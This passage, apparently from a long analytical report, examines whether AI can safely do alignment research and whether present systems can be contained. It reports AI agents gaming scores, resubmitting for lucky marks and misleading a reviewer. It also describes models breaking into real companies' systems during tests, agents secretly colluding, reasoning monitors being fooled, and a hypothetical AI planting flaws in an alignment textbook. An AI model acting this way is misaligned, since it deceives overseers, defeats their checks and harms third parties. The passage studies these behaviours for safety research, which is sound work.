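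### The proofs for 123 software libraries

People need to know that software won't let attackers in. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take years of expert effort. The usual comparison is with seL4, the core of an operating system, which people verified in 2009. That took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

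OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a language for computer-checked proofs. Nobody will read them all, but a computer can check every step.

The statements came from tests that people had already written. The libraries belong to a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program huge amounts of varied input to see whether any of it causes a crash. A fuzz test covers only the inputs it tries. The researchers turned the tests into formal statements that no input makes the program crash, and Claude proved them for inputs of up to 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so ordinary testing could never cover them all. During this work, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared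 fixes for them. One bug, in a widely used library called libexpat, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers 239 specific entry points in the libraries' code, running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. It rules out only crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, so the libraries could still be insecure in other ways. For example, a program that accepted every password would pass as long as it did so without crashing. The seL4 team proved that its code does what a detailed specification requires, which is a much stronger result, so the comparison of effort somewhat overstates Claude's achievement.

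Errors can also occur in parts of a system that nobody has proved correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz-testing a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The testing found a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the software that the verified program needs to run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system.

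Nobody knows how to write "this AI has the aims its developers intend" in a form that Lean or Rocq could check, which is a serious obstacle for alignment. By contrast, "this program never writes outside its own memory" is a short statement that experts can agree on. A proof could still help to contain an AI, for example by showing that the software around it has no memory errors it could exploit. That would raise D without anyone formalising the AI's aims.

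### A textbook from a boxed AI

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's argument, one participant proposed a test case in which developers isolate a language model and ask it for a textbook on alignment, equal to what ten mathematicians of Terence Tao's ability could write in twenty years. Human experts then check it. The participant thought that so much work would probably solve alignment, and that it would be much harder for an AI at this level to slip a malicious error past the experts.

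Twenty years of work by ten people is 200 person-years. If checking takes a tenth as long, forty experts could finish in six months. They could rely on the result more for some chapters than for others.

Theorems would be the safest part, because the AI could supply Lean proofs and the experts would have to read only the definitions and statements. A deceptive AI would therefore put the flaw in a definition. For instance, it might define a "safe" AI as one that never resists an order to shut down, which would count an AI as safe even if it prevented anyone from giving the order.

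Machine learning engineers could check the experiments by repeating them. If the textbook claimed that a training method made small models more honest, they could train some and see. But these tests would not expose a method that works on every model weak enough to test safely and fails on a much stronger one. The author might include such a method by mistake or seek one out deliberately. The engineers could refuse to use the method on models stronger than those they had tested, but then they would give up much of what they had wanted the textbook for.

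The chapters that connect the mathematics to real AI systems would be the hardest to check. They would have to explain why a trained network meets the theorems' conditions, and why meeting them keeps people safe. Only experts could judge these explanations, and none has yet built an aligned superintelligence to compare them with. Another participant in the discussion argued that most alignment work is of this kind, and involves puzzling over how agents build other agents rather than working out difficult proofs.

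Suppose reviewers catch 90 percent of planted flaws. An author who plants ten has about a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through, but the reviewers will almost certainly catch another and throw the whole textbook away. A careful author would therefore plant only one, where it expected the reviewers to be weakest. Their success rate with ordinary mistakes is a poor guide to their chance of catching that flaw, because ordinary mistakes aren't concentrated in the reviewers' blind spots.

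The participant who proposed the textbook suggested resetting the AI and asking for several textbooks, so that no copy knew what the others had written. If each of ten textbooks independently had an even chance of containing a particular planted flaw, all ten would contain it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But copies of one model are not independent. If there were a 10 percent chance that the model's training led every copy to plant the same flaw, asking for more copies would not reduce the risk below about 10 percent. Using different models from different companies would help more, though Yudkowsky argues in point 35 that sufficiently advanced AIs could agree to approve each other's work. He says his example of such a deal excludes AIs at human level, so this objection may not apply to the first systems able to write the textbook.

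The participants also disagreed about whether an AI would learn to deceive people before it could write the textbook. The proposer thought it would be better at mathematics first, because humans evolved to resist manipulation but not to do mathematics. Critics replied that people fall for crude tricks every day, and that designing a secure AI takes the kind of thinking that finds weaknesses in both people and programs. The proposer answered that many people are brilliant at computer security but bad at deceiving anyone. That is true of people, but an AI trained on most human writing has had far more examples of deception to learn from than any security researcher.

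### Which claims survive

Yudkowsky's argument holds for a plan whose effects depend on facts people don't know, if people can check it only by reading it and could not recover from a mistake. They would then need some other reason to trust the plan's author. Nanotechnology fits this description well, and so may the parts of alignment research that connect theory to systems nobody can safely test. But he goes too far if he means that every useful output of a superhuman AI is like this. People can now rely on proofs of software security that would have taken them centuries to write, and they can do so whatever Claude wants.

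Christiano is right that people can check work they could not have done when they can state precisely what they want, or can repeat a test without disaster. But "virtually every domain" is too broad when whoever produced the work may be trying to deceive them, because such deception is rare in ordinary research. Shah's point holds where people refuse to act on plans they can't follow.

For alignment research, the two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much of the work people can put into a form that a computer or a safe experiment can check. People would have to do the rest themselves or trust the AI's work without checking it.

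## What AI systems have contributed to alignment research so far

In 2026, AI systems did some alignment research with little human help, so the argument about delegating it no longer rests only on thought experiments. A computer could score nearly all of this work, which makes it the easiest kind to check. Most of the published experiments come from Anthropic, which has an interest in good results because it sells Claude and hopes to use it for this work, but it has released its code so that others can repeat the experiments.

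*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that trained other models to flatter users less, show less political bias and resist some jailbreaks. Two larger studies followed in April and August.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

If AI becomes much cleverer than people, people will have to train systems whose answers they are poor at judging. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave Claude a small version of this problem, with a weak language model in place of the people. The weak model read pairs of chatbot replies and marked which it thought was better, often wrongly. A model eight times its size then had to learn from those marks. A good training method gets the larger model to use what it already knows and outperform the weak one, while a poor method makes it copy the weak model's mistakes.

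The study measures success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the teacher's score, c is the student's score when trained on the correct answers, and s is the student's score when trained on the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher picks the better reply 60 percent of the time, and a student trained on the correct answers does so 80 percent of the time. If a student trained on the teacher's answers reaches 65 percent, it has recovered a quarter of the gap, so its PGR is 0.25.

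Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and the best of these reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had an isolated workspace, a vague suggestion of where to start, and a forum for sharing results. They chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and sent their predictions to a server, which returned a score. They reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

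The comparison is somewhat biased in Claude's favor. The two people had about a seventh of the agents' time if they worked eight-hour days. They were also adjusting known methods, while the agents could look for new ones. The agents could submit as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

The methods had mixed success on other problems, which are a better test of them. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on judging answers in mathematics and 0.47 on judging computer code, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code.

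The researchers also tried one of the methods on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates the chance that each of the teacher's marks is wrong, based partly on which of the two replies the strong model prefers, and trains the student on corrected marks. It raised the score by half a point, which is within the noise. Sonnet's preferences, which the researchers measured in only one simple way, were too weak to correct the marks.

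The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method failed in production, and Anthropic's summary also calls the method that failed the most effective one. But Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top ideas and give its earlier score as 0.78, so its failure is only indirect evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They do say that the agents tend to find ideas that exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

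The study also bears on whether many ordinary thinkers can replace one exceptional one. Without separate starting points, the nine copies soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result. A fixed workflow also held them back. Anthropic suggests that a large number of inexpensive attempts might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. That is plausible when a score can pick out one good idea from hundreds of bad ones, but otherwise someone has to read them all to find it.

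### Ten failures with known tests

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude ten kinds of bad behaviour to train out of small open-weight models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour. They read a survey of earlier research compiled by other agents, proposed training methods, tested each method for about half an hour on a single chip, and posted the results on a shared leaderboard. They were not allowed to train the small model to imitate Claude or any other strong model.

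Each behaviour had three to five tests. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half its gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a method that does well on only some of them. If a method closes 90 percent of the gap on one test and 40 percent on another, its combined score is 60 percent. If it closes none of the gap on the second, its score is zero.

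| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised | 67% |
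| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secretive actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

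For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on another test the agents had never seen. The gains held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also used Petri, a tool in which one AI invents situations to tempt another into misbehaving, and found improvement in almost every case.

The researchers then asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, giving each up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and Claude took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' methods closed an average of 20 percent. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it sets Claude's best methods against the average human one. Claude's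 best method for deception was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal.

The people also never saw how their ideas performed, so they couldn't improve them, whereas Claude got a result after every attempt. The best score from many attempts is also partly luck. If 150 methods were equally good but random variation typically moved each score by three points, the luckiest would look about eight points better than it is. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence for dividing the work rather than as a direct comparison. Under that division, people choose the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

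The researchers also started 30 new runs from ideas that people had written, and these did no better than 30 runs in which Claude chose its own direction. For problems of this kind, an experienced researcher's first idea seems to add little to what the agents can find in the literature.

Anthropic's summary says the methods improved test results without degrading the models' capabilities, but the full report supports a weaker claim. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The samples were so small that the capability check could reject a method only if the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points, so a moderate loss would pass. A developer would care about this because competitors will be tempted to skip a safety method that makes a product noticeably worse.

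### Aligning a slightly stronger model

The August experiments mostly used a strong model to repair much weaker ones, but delegation would eventually require an AI to align a successor more capable than itself. Chen and colleagues made a first attempt at this by having Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Opus scores slightly higher than Sonnet on an index of general capability, 158 to 156. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of all ten failures. The released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

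This resembles one link in the chain of successors that Clymer proposed, in which each AI aligns another that is only a little more capable. The result is encouraging for his side, with several reservations. The early version of Opus had already received some alignment training, so Sonnet did not have to create good behaviour from scratch. Sonnet was also improving the model's score on the audit itself, which the main experiments had used as a separate test. Nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on other tasks.

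Anthropic calls Sonnet's solution roughly 15,000 times as efficient as its production procedure because the solution used so little data. But the production procedure also has to handle faults outside the ten, so the two aren't directly comparable.

### Agents that chase the score

In both studies, some agents tried to raise their scores without doing the work. In April, one agent found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the student to pick that answer and ignore the teacher. When the task was to judge code, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Agents also extracted hidden answers from the scoring server by submitting two sets of predictions that differed in one answer and keeping whichever scored higher.

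Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very low, around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

The August study had stronger defences against cheating. Agents handed over a trained model instead of a list of answers, and a second copy of Claude had to approve their code before it ran. Claude Opus 4.8 then searched the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated the tests, and in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan (some fell into more than one group). None of the 39 produced a method that the researchers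 reported as a success.

The 2.4 percent figure includes only the cheating that the monitor detected. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

The cheating fits Yudkowsky's account of an AI that searches for whatever raises its score and finds a way around each obstacle. It falls short of plotting, since an agent that reruns an experiment until it gets lucky has no evident aim beyond the leaderboard. Deliberate sabotage would be a more serious danger to research delegated to AI. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to evade detection, and that an agent more intent on its reward could tamper with the scoring itself.

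### Work that has no good score

People can't always tell from the score whether an automated alignment run went well. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three projects that each gave four to six Claude agents about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* describes Arcadia's alignment group as eight people in London who work closely with the UK's AI Security Institute.

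In one project, the agents taught a model some invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. The team later paused the agents' conversations to question them and found behavior the researcher had missed. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, and another had started tuning directly against the hidden test. A third had decided that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions to exploit the noise. None of this spoiled the result.

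In another project, the score accidentally turned out to be unusable. The agents had to install a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger, so firmly that later training would not remove it. Their first attempts got full marks, so the score could no longer distinguish a good method from a better one. The agents devised harder tests and used them to find a method that worked. Arcadia considers this by far its most successful run, and the agents did much the same when the team repeated it. The result supports delegation, because the agents seem to have understood what the researchers wanted and pursued it without being given a usable score. But an experiment can show whether a backdoor survives, so the agents could build a new score when the old one failed.

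The third project was closer to the conceptual work that worries sceptics. The agents had to collect evidence for an essay arguing that Claude's opinions about AI safety were spreading to the people who study it. The essay could not be graded by experiment, so a language model graded it. After about 150 submissions the essay had barely changed, because the agents had worked out that the judge's marks varied at random and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher mark. When the researchers told them to do good science instead, they went back to pursuing a higher score. One agent, restarted with no memory of the contest, began gathering real data but returned to resubmitting after it lost first place on the leaderboard. Arcadia concedes that asking for only one side of an argument may have encouraged this behaviour.

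A reader who commented on the post had a similar experience on a much smaller scale. The commenter asked Claude Fable to write a program that redraws pictures with polygons, and told it that only the program's performance on unseen pictures mattered. The last 13 of Claude Fable's 20 submissions were the same program with different random settings, which could raise the score on the visible test but could hardly improve performance on new pictures.

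Honest agents could also mislead people about work that is hard to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that even if no agent sabotages anything, automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment that a model is safe. One reason is that errors in different studies are correlated, because the agents share training, the studies share assumptions, and the human reviewers share blind spots.

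Averaging many studies helps much less when their errors are correlated. If 100 studies each have an independent error of typical size σ, their average has an error of about σ/10. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average is σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/100). With ρ at 0.25, that is about half of σ, and a million more studies would hardly reduce it. A company that treated its agents' 100 studies as independent would then underestimate the error of their average by a factor of about five.

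*AI safety isn't so unique* answers that other sciences also lack a direct score for training AI. Nobody can train an AI by rewarding it each time it cures Alzheimer's disease, because it takes too long to find out whether a treatment works. Medical researchers have to use quicker and less direct measures, and alignment researchers can do the same. This is a good reply to the claim that work without a direct score can't be automated at all, but it is less reassuring about the consequences of a mistake. When a promising measure turns out not to predict a cure, medical researchers learn this from a trial and try something else. By Yudkowsky's account, nobody gets to try again if a measure of alignment stops predicting good behaviour once an AI is strong enough to take over.

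### How much time agents save

OpenAI's reports concern AI research in general, but they help show how much the difference between scored and unscored work matters. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's agents did more and more of the practical work between January and August but rarely did high-level planning.

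OpenAI published more detailed figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but at 25 percent of those that involved complex code for running finished models.

How much time an agent with a 46 percent success rate saves depends on how long its results take to check. Suppose a researcher gives the agent a three-hour task, checks the result, and does the task personally if the agent failed. On average, this takes the researcher about 1.6 hours (0.54 × 3) plus the time spent checking. If a computer checks the result at once, the researcher saves nearly half the time. If the check takes the researcher half an hour, the total is about 2.1 hours. If it takes an hour and a half, delegating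 is slower than doing the work alone. Because of this difference in checking time, the same agent can save a lot of time on a benchmark but waste time on a theory, even if it succeeds equally often at both.

### How each side can read the results

This year's evidence supports the view that AI can do useful work below the danger threshold. In 2022 Christiano expected AI systems to start by suggesting ideas and proposing fixes, well before they were dangerous. Shah's 2021 examples of safe assistance included searching for inputs that make a model misbehave and then training the behaviour away, and the August study comes close to that. Its agents did better than experienced people's first proposals, at about $4 an hour, while their developers ran them on a fixed budget and could end the experiment at any time. Developers can therefore already use AI for alignment work of this kind before it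 becomes too dangerous to contain.

Yudkowsky can accept all of this, because he never thought such help would be enough and because good behaviour on a test does not reveal a model's goals. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic made a related distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), writing that most current models seem pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones.

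The studies covered failures that people already knew how to measure and were not designed to settle that disagreement. Chen and colleagues say agents have nothing to work on when a failure has no test, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. They also expect progress to slow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some failures may appear only when a model works for days, and an agent that needs a week for each attempt can make only about fifty a year. Capabilities, which are easier to measure, could meanwhile improve faster.

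The optimists' best answer is Carlsmith's, that work that can be scored may help with work that can't. Partly for this reason, Wen and colleagues chose to study in April how an AI can learn good judgement from a weak teacher. People are weak teachers on vague research questions, so they could use a general solution to train AI systems to judge such questions, which would make it possible to score some of that work. So far, Claude has found methods that work well for small models on questions with known answers, but the one that Anthropic tried on a commercial model made no measurable difference.

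## Whether present systems can still be stopped, and for how long

The agents in those experiments worked on a fixed budget, and their developers could stop them at any time. How long that will remain true is another factual question on which the two sides disagree. The answer depends on where the danger threshold D lies and how fast AI is approaching it.

Stopping an AI has at least five parts. Its developers have to keep it inside its intended environment, and somebody has to notice what it does there. The developers also have to be able to shut it down and recall any copies elsewhere. If all of that fails, the public has to be able to resist it.

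These parts can fail separately. A laboratory whose model gets onto the open internet can still cut the power to its own servers, and a company that doesn't know what its model did last month can still switch it off today. If each part failed a fifth of the time, independently of the others, all five would fail together about once in 3,000 cases. But if an AI were trying to escape, the failures would be less independent, because the skills it used to get out of a test environment might also let it disable the monitors.

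### Break-ins during tests

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve a secret from another machine as part of an invented scenario. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The models also ran without the safeguards against hacking used in Anthropic's released versions, as is normal in such tests.

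| Model | What it did | How it understood its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Put a malicious package in a public software repository; 15 systems installed it, and the model got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts belonging to unrelated third parties | Decided it was on a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
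| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | Knew the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

These were failures of the first part, keeping a system in its test environment. They are weak evidence about how strong a barrier the models could break, because the tests had not been properly isolated. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the partner company that built the tests had isolated them as intended. But D depends on the precautions people actually take, and the same mistake affected tests of four models, so Wentworth's doubt that any sizeable company will do everything right looks reasonable.

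The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had this problem, as Anthropic did. It reported in August that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that this happened in a small number of runs, in which the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have.

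Anthropic blames its models' recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and their biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through its attack, edited to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it.

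This resembles the mindless search that Yudkowsky described to Ngo. But Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no attempt to evade oversight and no cooperation between agents. The models did not try to defeat the people running them, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether they could have. The incidents are better evidence that developers don't reliably get the behaviour they intend.

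Anthropic's finding about cooperation doesn't extend to other companies. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had been secretly communicating and working together before their July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Noticing what happened

Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and reported them on July 30. It had missed some runs that also had internet access, and came across the fourth incident in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It had happened in January, about seven months before Anthropic learned that its model had broken into somebody's systems.

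Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan looked for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

Anthropic found that the models never tried to conceal their actions, which is reassuring about these four cases. It is weaker evidence about models in general, because a model that hid an attack well would be less likely to appear among the cases. The first scan reduces this worry somewhat, since it looked for traces of network activity and did not rely on what a model wrote about its intentions. METR is now investigating the incidents independently, with access to records from outside the period when they occurred.

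Anthropic also tested its monitors on this behaviour. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught it reliably. The hacking safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. But a newer type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case, the worst of them. Based on the model's reasoning, it classified the environment as a simulation in which nobody was being harmed.

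That failure is a problem for plans to contain AI by having other AI read its thoughts. The model may not have meant to mislead anyone, since the argument it used to justify its own actions was enough to convince the monitor. Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it wrote that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and in September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

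*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. If so, laboratories are getting better at restricting their systems but worse at detecting when one needs to be stopped.

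### Shutting down and recalling copies

People can still shut down a model that runs only on its developer's servers. Anthropic disabled two of its models for every customer in June, after the American government's order. The four break-ins are consistent with this, since each run involved a single copy of Claude and in some cases the model tried to end the task itself. Each run took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to end it.

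None of this was a hard test, because the models did not resist. Nobody has shown that a company could shut down a highly capable model that was trying to stay on and had a few hours' warning. The company would probably succeed with present models if all the copies were in its own data centres. But if the model had already copied itself to servers rented under a false name, cutting the power to those data centres would leave the outside copies running.

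It is already impossible to recall every copy of an open-weight model, because anybody can download and keep one. The remaining defence is that these models are weaker than the best ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to estimate that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

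The lag makes it possible to learn from closed models before anyone can download their equivalents. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous on the day it goes on sale, its developer can withdraw it. But an open-weight model of similar ability will appear about three months later if the lag stays the same, and nobody will be able to withdraw that one. In those three months, people could repair whatever the closed model could attack, or persuade the developer of the open-weight model not to publish it. Developers who keep their best models to themselves have a longer lead than Raschka's figure suggests, since he compared only public models.

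### Resisting an AI at large

The fifth part is the hardest to test, because nobody can safely let an AI attack the world to see whether it would succeed. The closest substitutes are simulated attacks on a small part of it. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

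The hardest test so far is called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it imitates a business network whose security design had been reviewed by experts, and the institute did not deliberately add a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

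Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 worth of computing. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but a low success rate is unlikely, since a model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would have only about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

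The conditions favoured the models. The network had no security team watching it, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A company with alert staff might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it, and a criminal using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get past its safeguards.

These conditions matter less to whether a misaligned AI could escape from its developer. Laboratories run some models internally without the safeguards they put on products, as Anthropic did in its tests. An AI doing research inside a company also has a head start, because it already has some access to the company's network. The most important difference is that the tests had no defenders, whereas a laboratory that suspected its model would watch it closely. Open-weight models are a separate worry because users can often remove their safeguards.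 If Epoch AI's estimate of the lag holds, people will be able to download a model this skilled at hacking by about mid-2027.

Defeating humanity would take much more than breaking into one company. An AI would have to survive while governments and companies hunted for it, and obtain electricity, chips, and people or machines to do physical work. None of the tests measured these abilities. The result is a good reason to think that D is lower for developers with ordinary corporate security than for those with much stronger defences, but it doesn't show that any present model is above D.

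### Why "low risk" does not locate the threshold

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, judges current models to be low-risk, but the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low.

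Such judgements combine the chance that a model tries to take over with the chance that it would succeed if it tried, which the claim about thresholds separates. The overall risk is roughly the product of the two. If they are 1 percent and 10 percent, the risk is one in a thousand. The risk is the same for a model that has a 0.1 percent chance of trying and is certain to succeed. The first model is below D by any reasonable standard and the second is far above it, but an assessor who reported only the overall risk would describe them identically.

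A person can agree with Hubinger about present models and still be unsure how far below D they are. For now, the evidence about ability supports his judgement. Present models work under supervision, their makers can switch them off, and the ones that got loose in 2026 pursued narrow tasks. But the risk is also low partly because the models mostly behave well, which is a reason to trust them rather than evidence that people could contain them.

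### How fast AI is improving

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

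The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Growth from one hour to 27 in twenty months is an average doubling time of 4.2 months, roughly consistent with the newer figure, although METR has since moved to harder tasks. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. At that rate, the window in the earlier example, from one-month to four-month tasks, would last about seven months instead of the twelve implied by the fourfold increase Barak had assumed in 2025.

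To find a horizon, METR has skilled people do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve to the model's results. The chance of success on a task of length t is approximately

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where h is the time horizon and k determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. This matters for danger because an AI that people will shut down after one failed attempt needs to be reliable. An AI that can fail unnoticed and try again does not.

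METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading too much into time horizons. A horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. The people METR hires don't know the project beforehand, so they resemble new employees more than experienced ones. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and models do worse on messier work.

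Other researchers have tested how reliable the time horizon measure is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

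A more serious objection is that METR's measure may not reflect real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on that measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He adds that the gap is growing. Taking over a company or a country is extremely messy work, so Naam's figures suggest that METR's horizon overstates how close AI is to doing it. They also suggest that AI is further from doing difficult alignment research unaided, so U may be further off as well.

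### Faster progress at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published a separate estimate for Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

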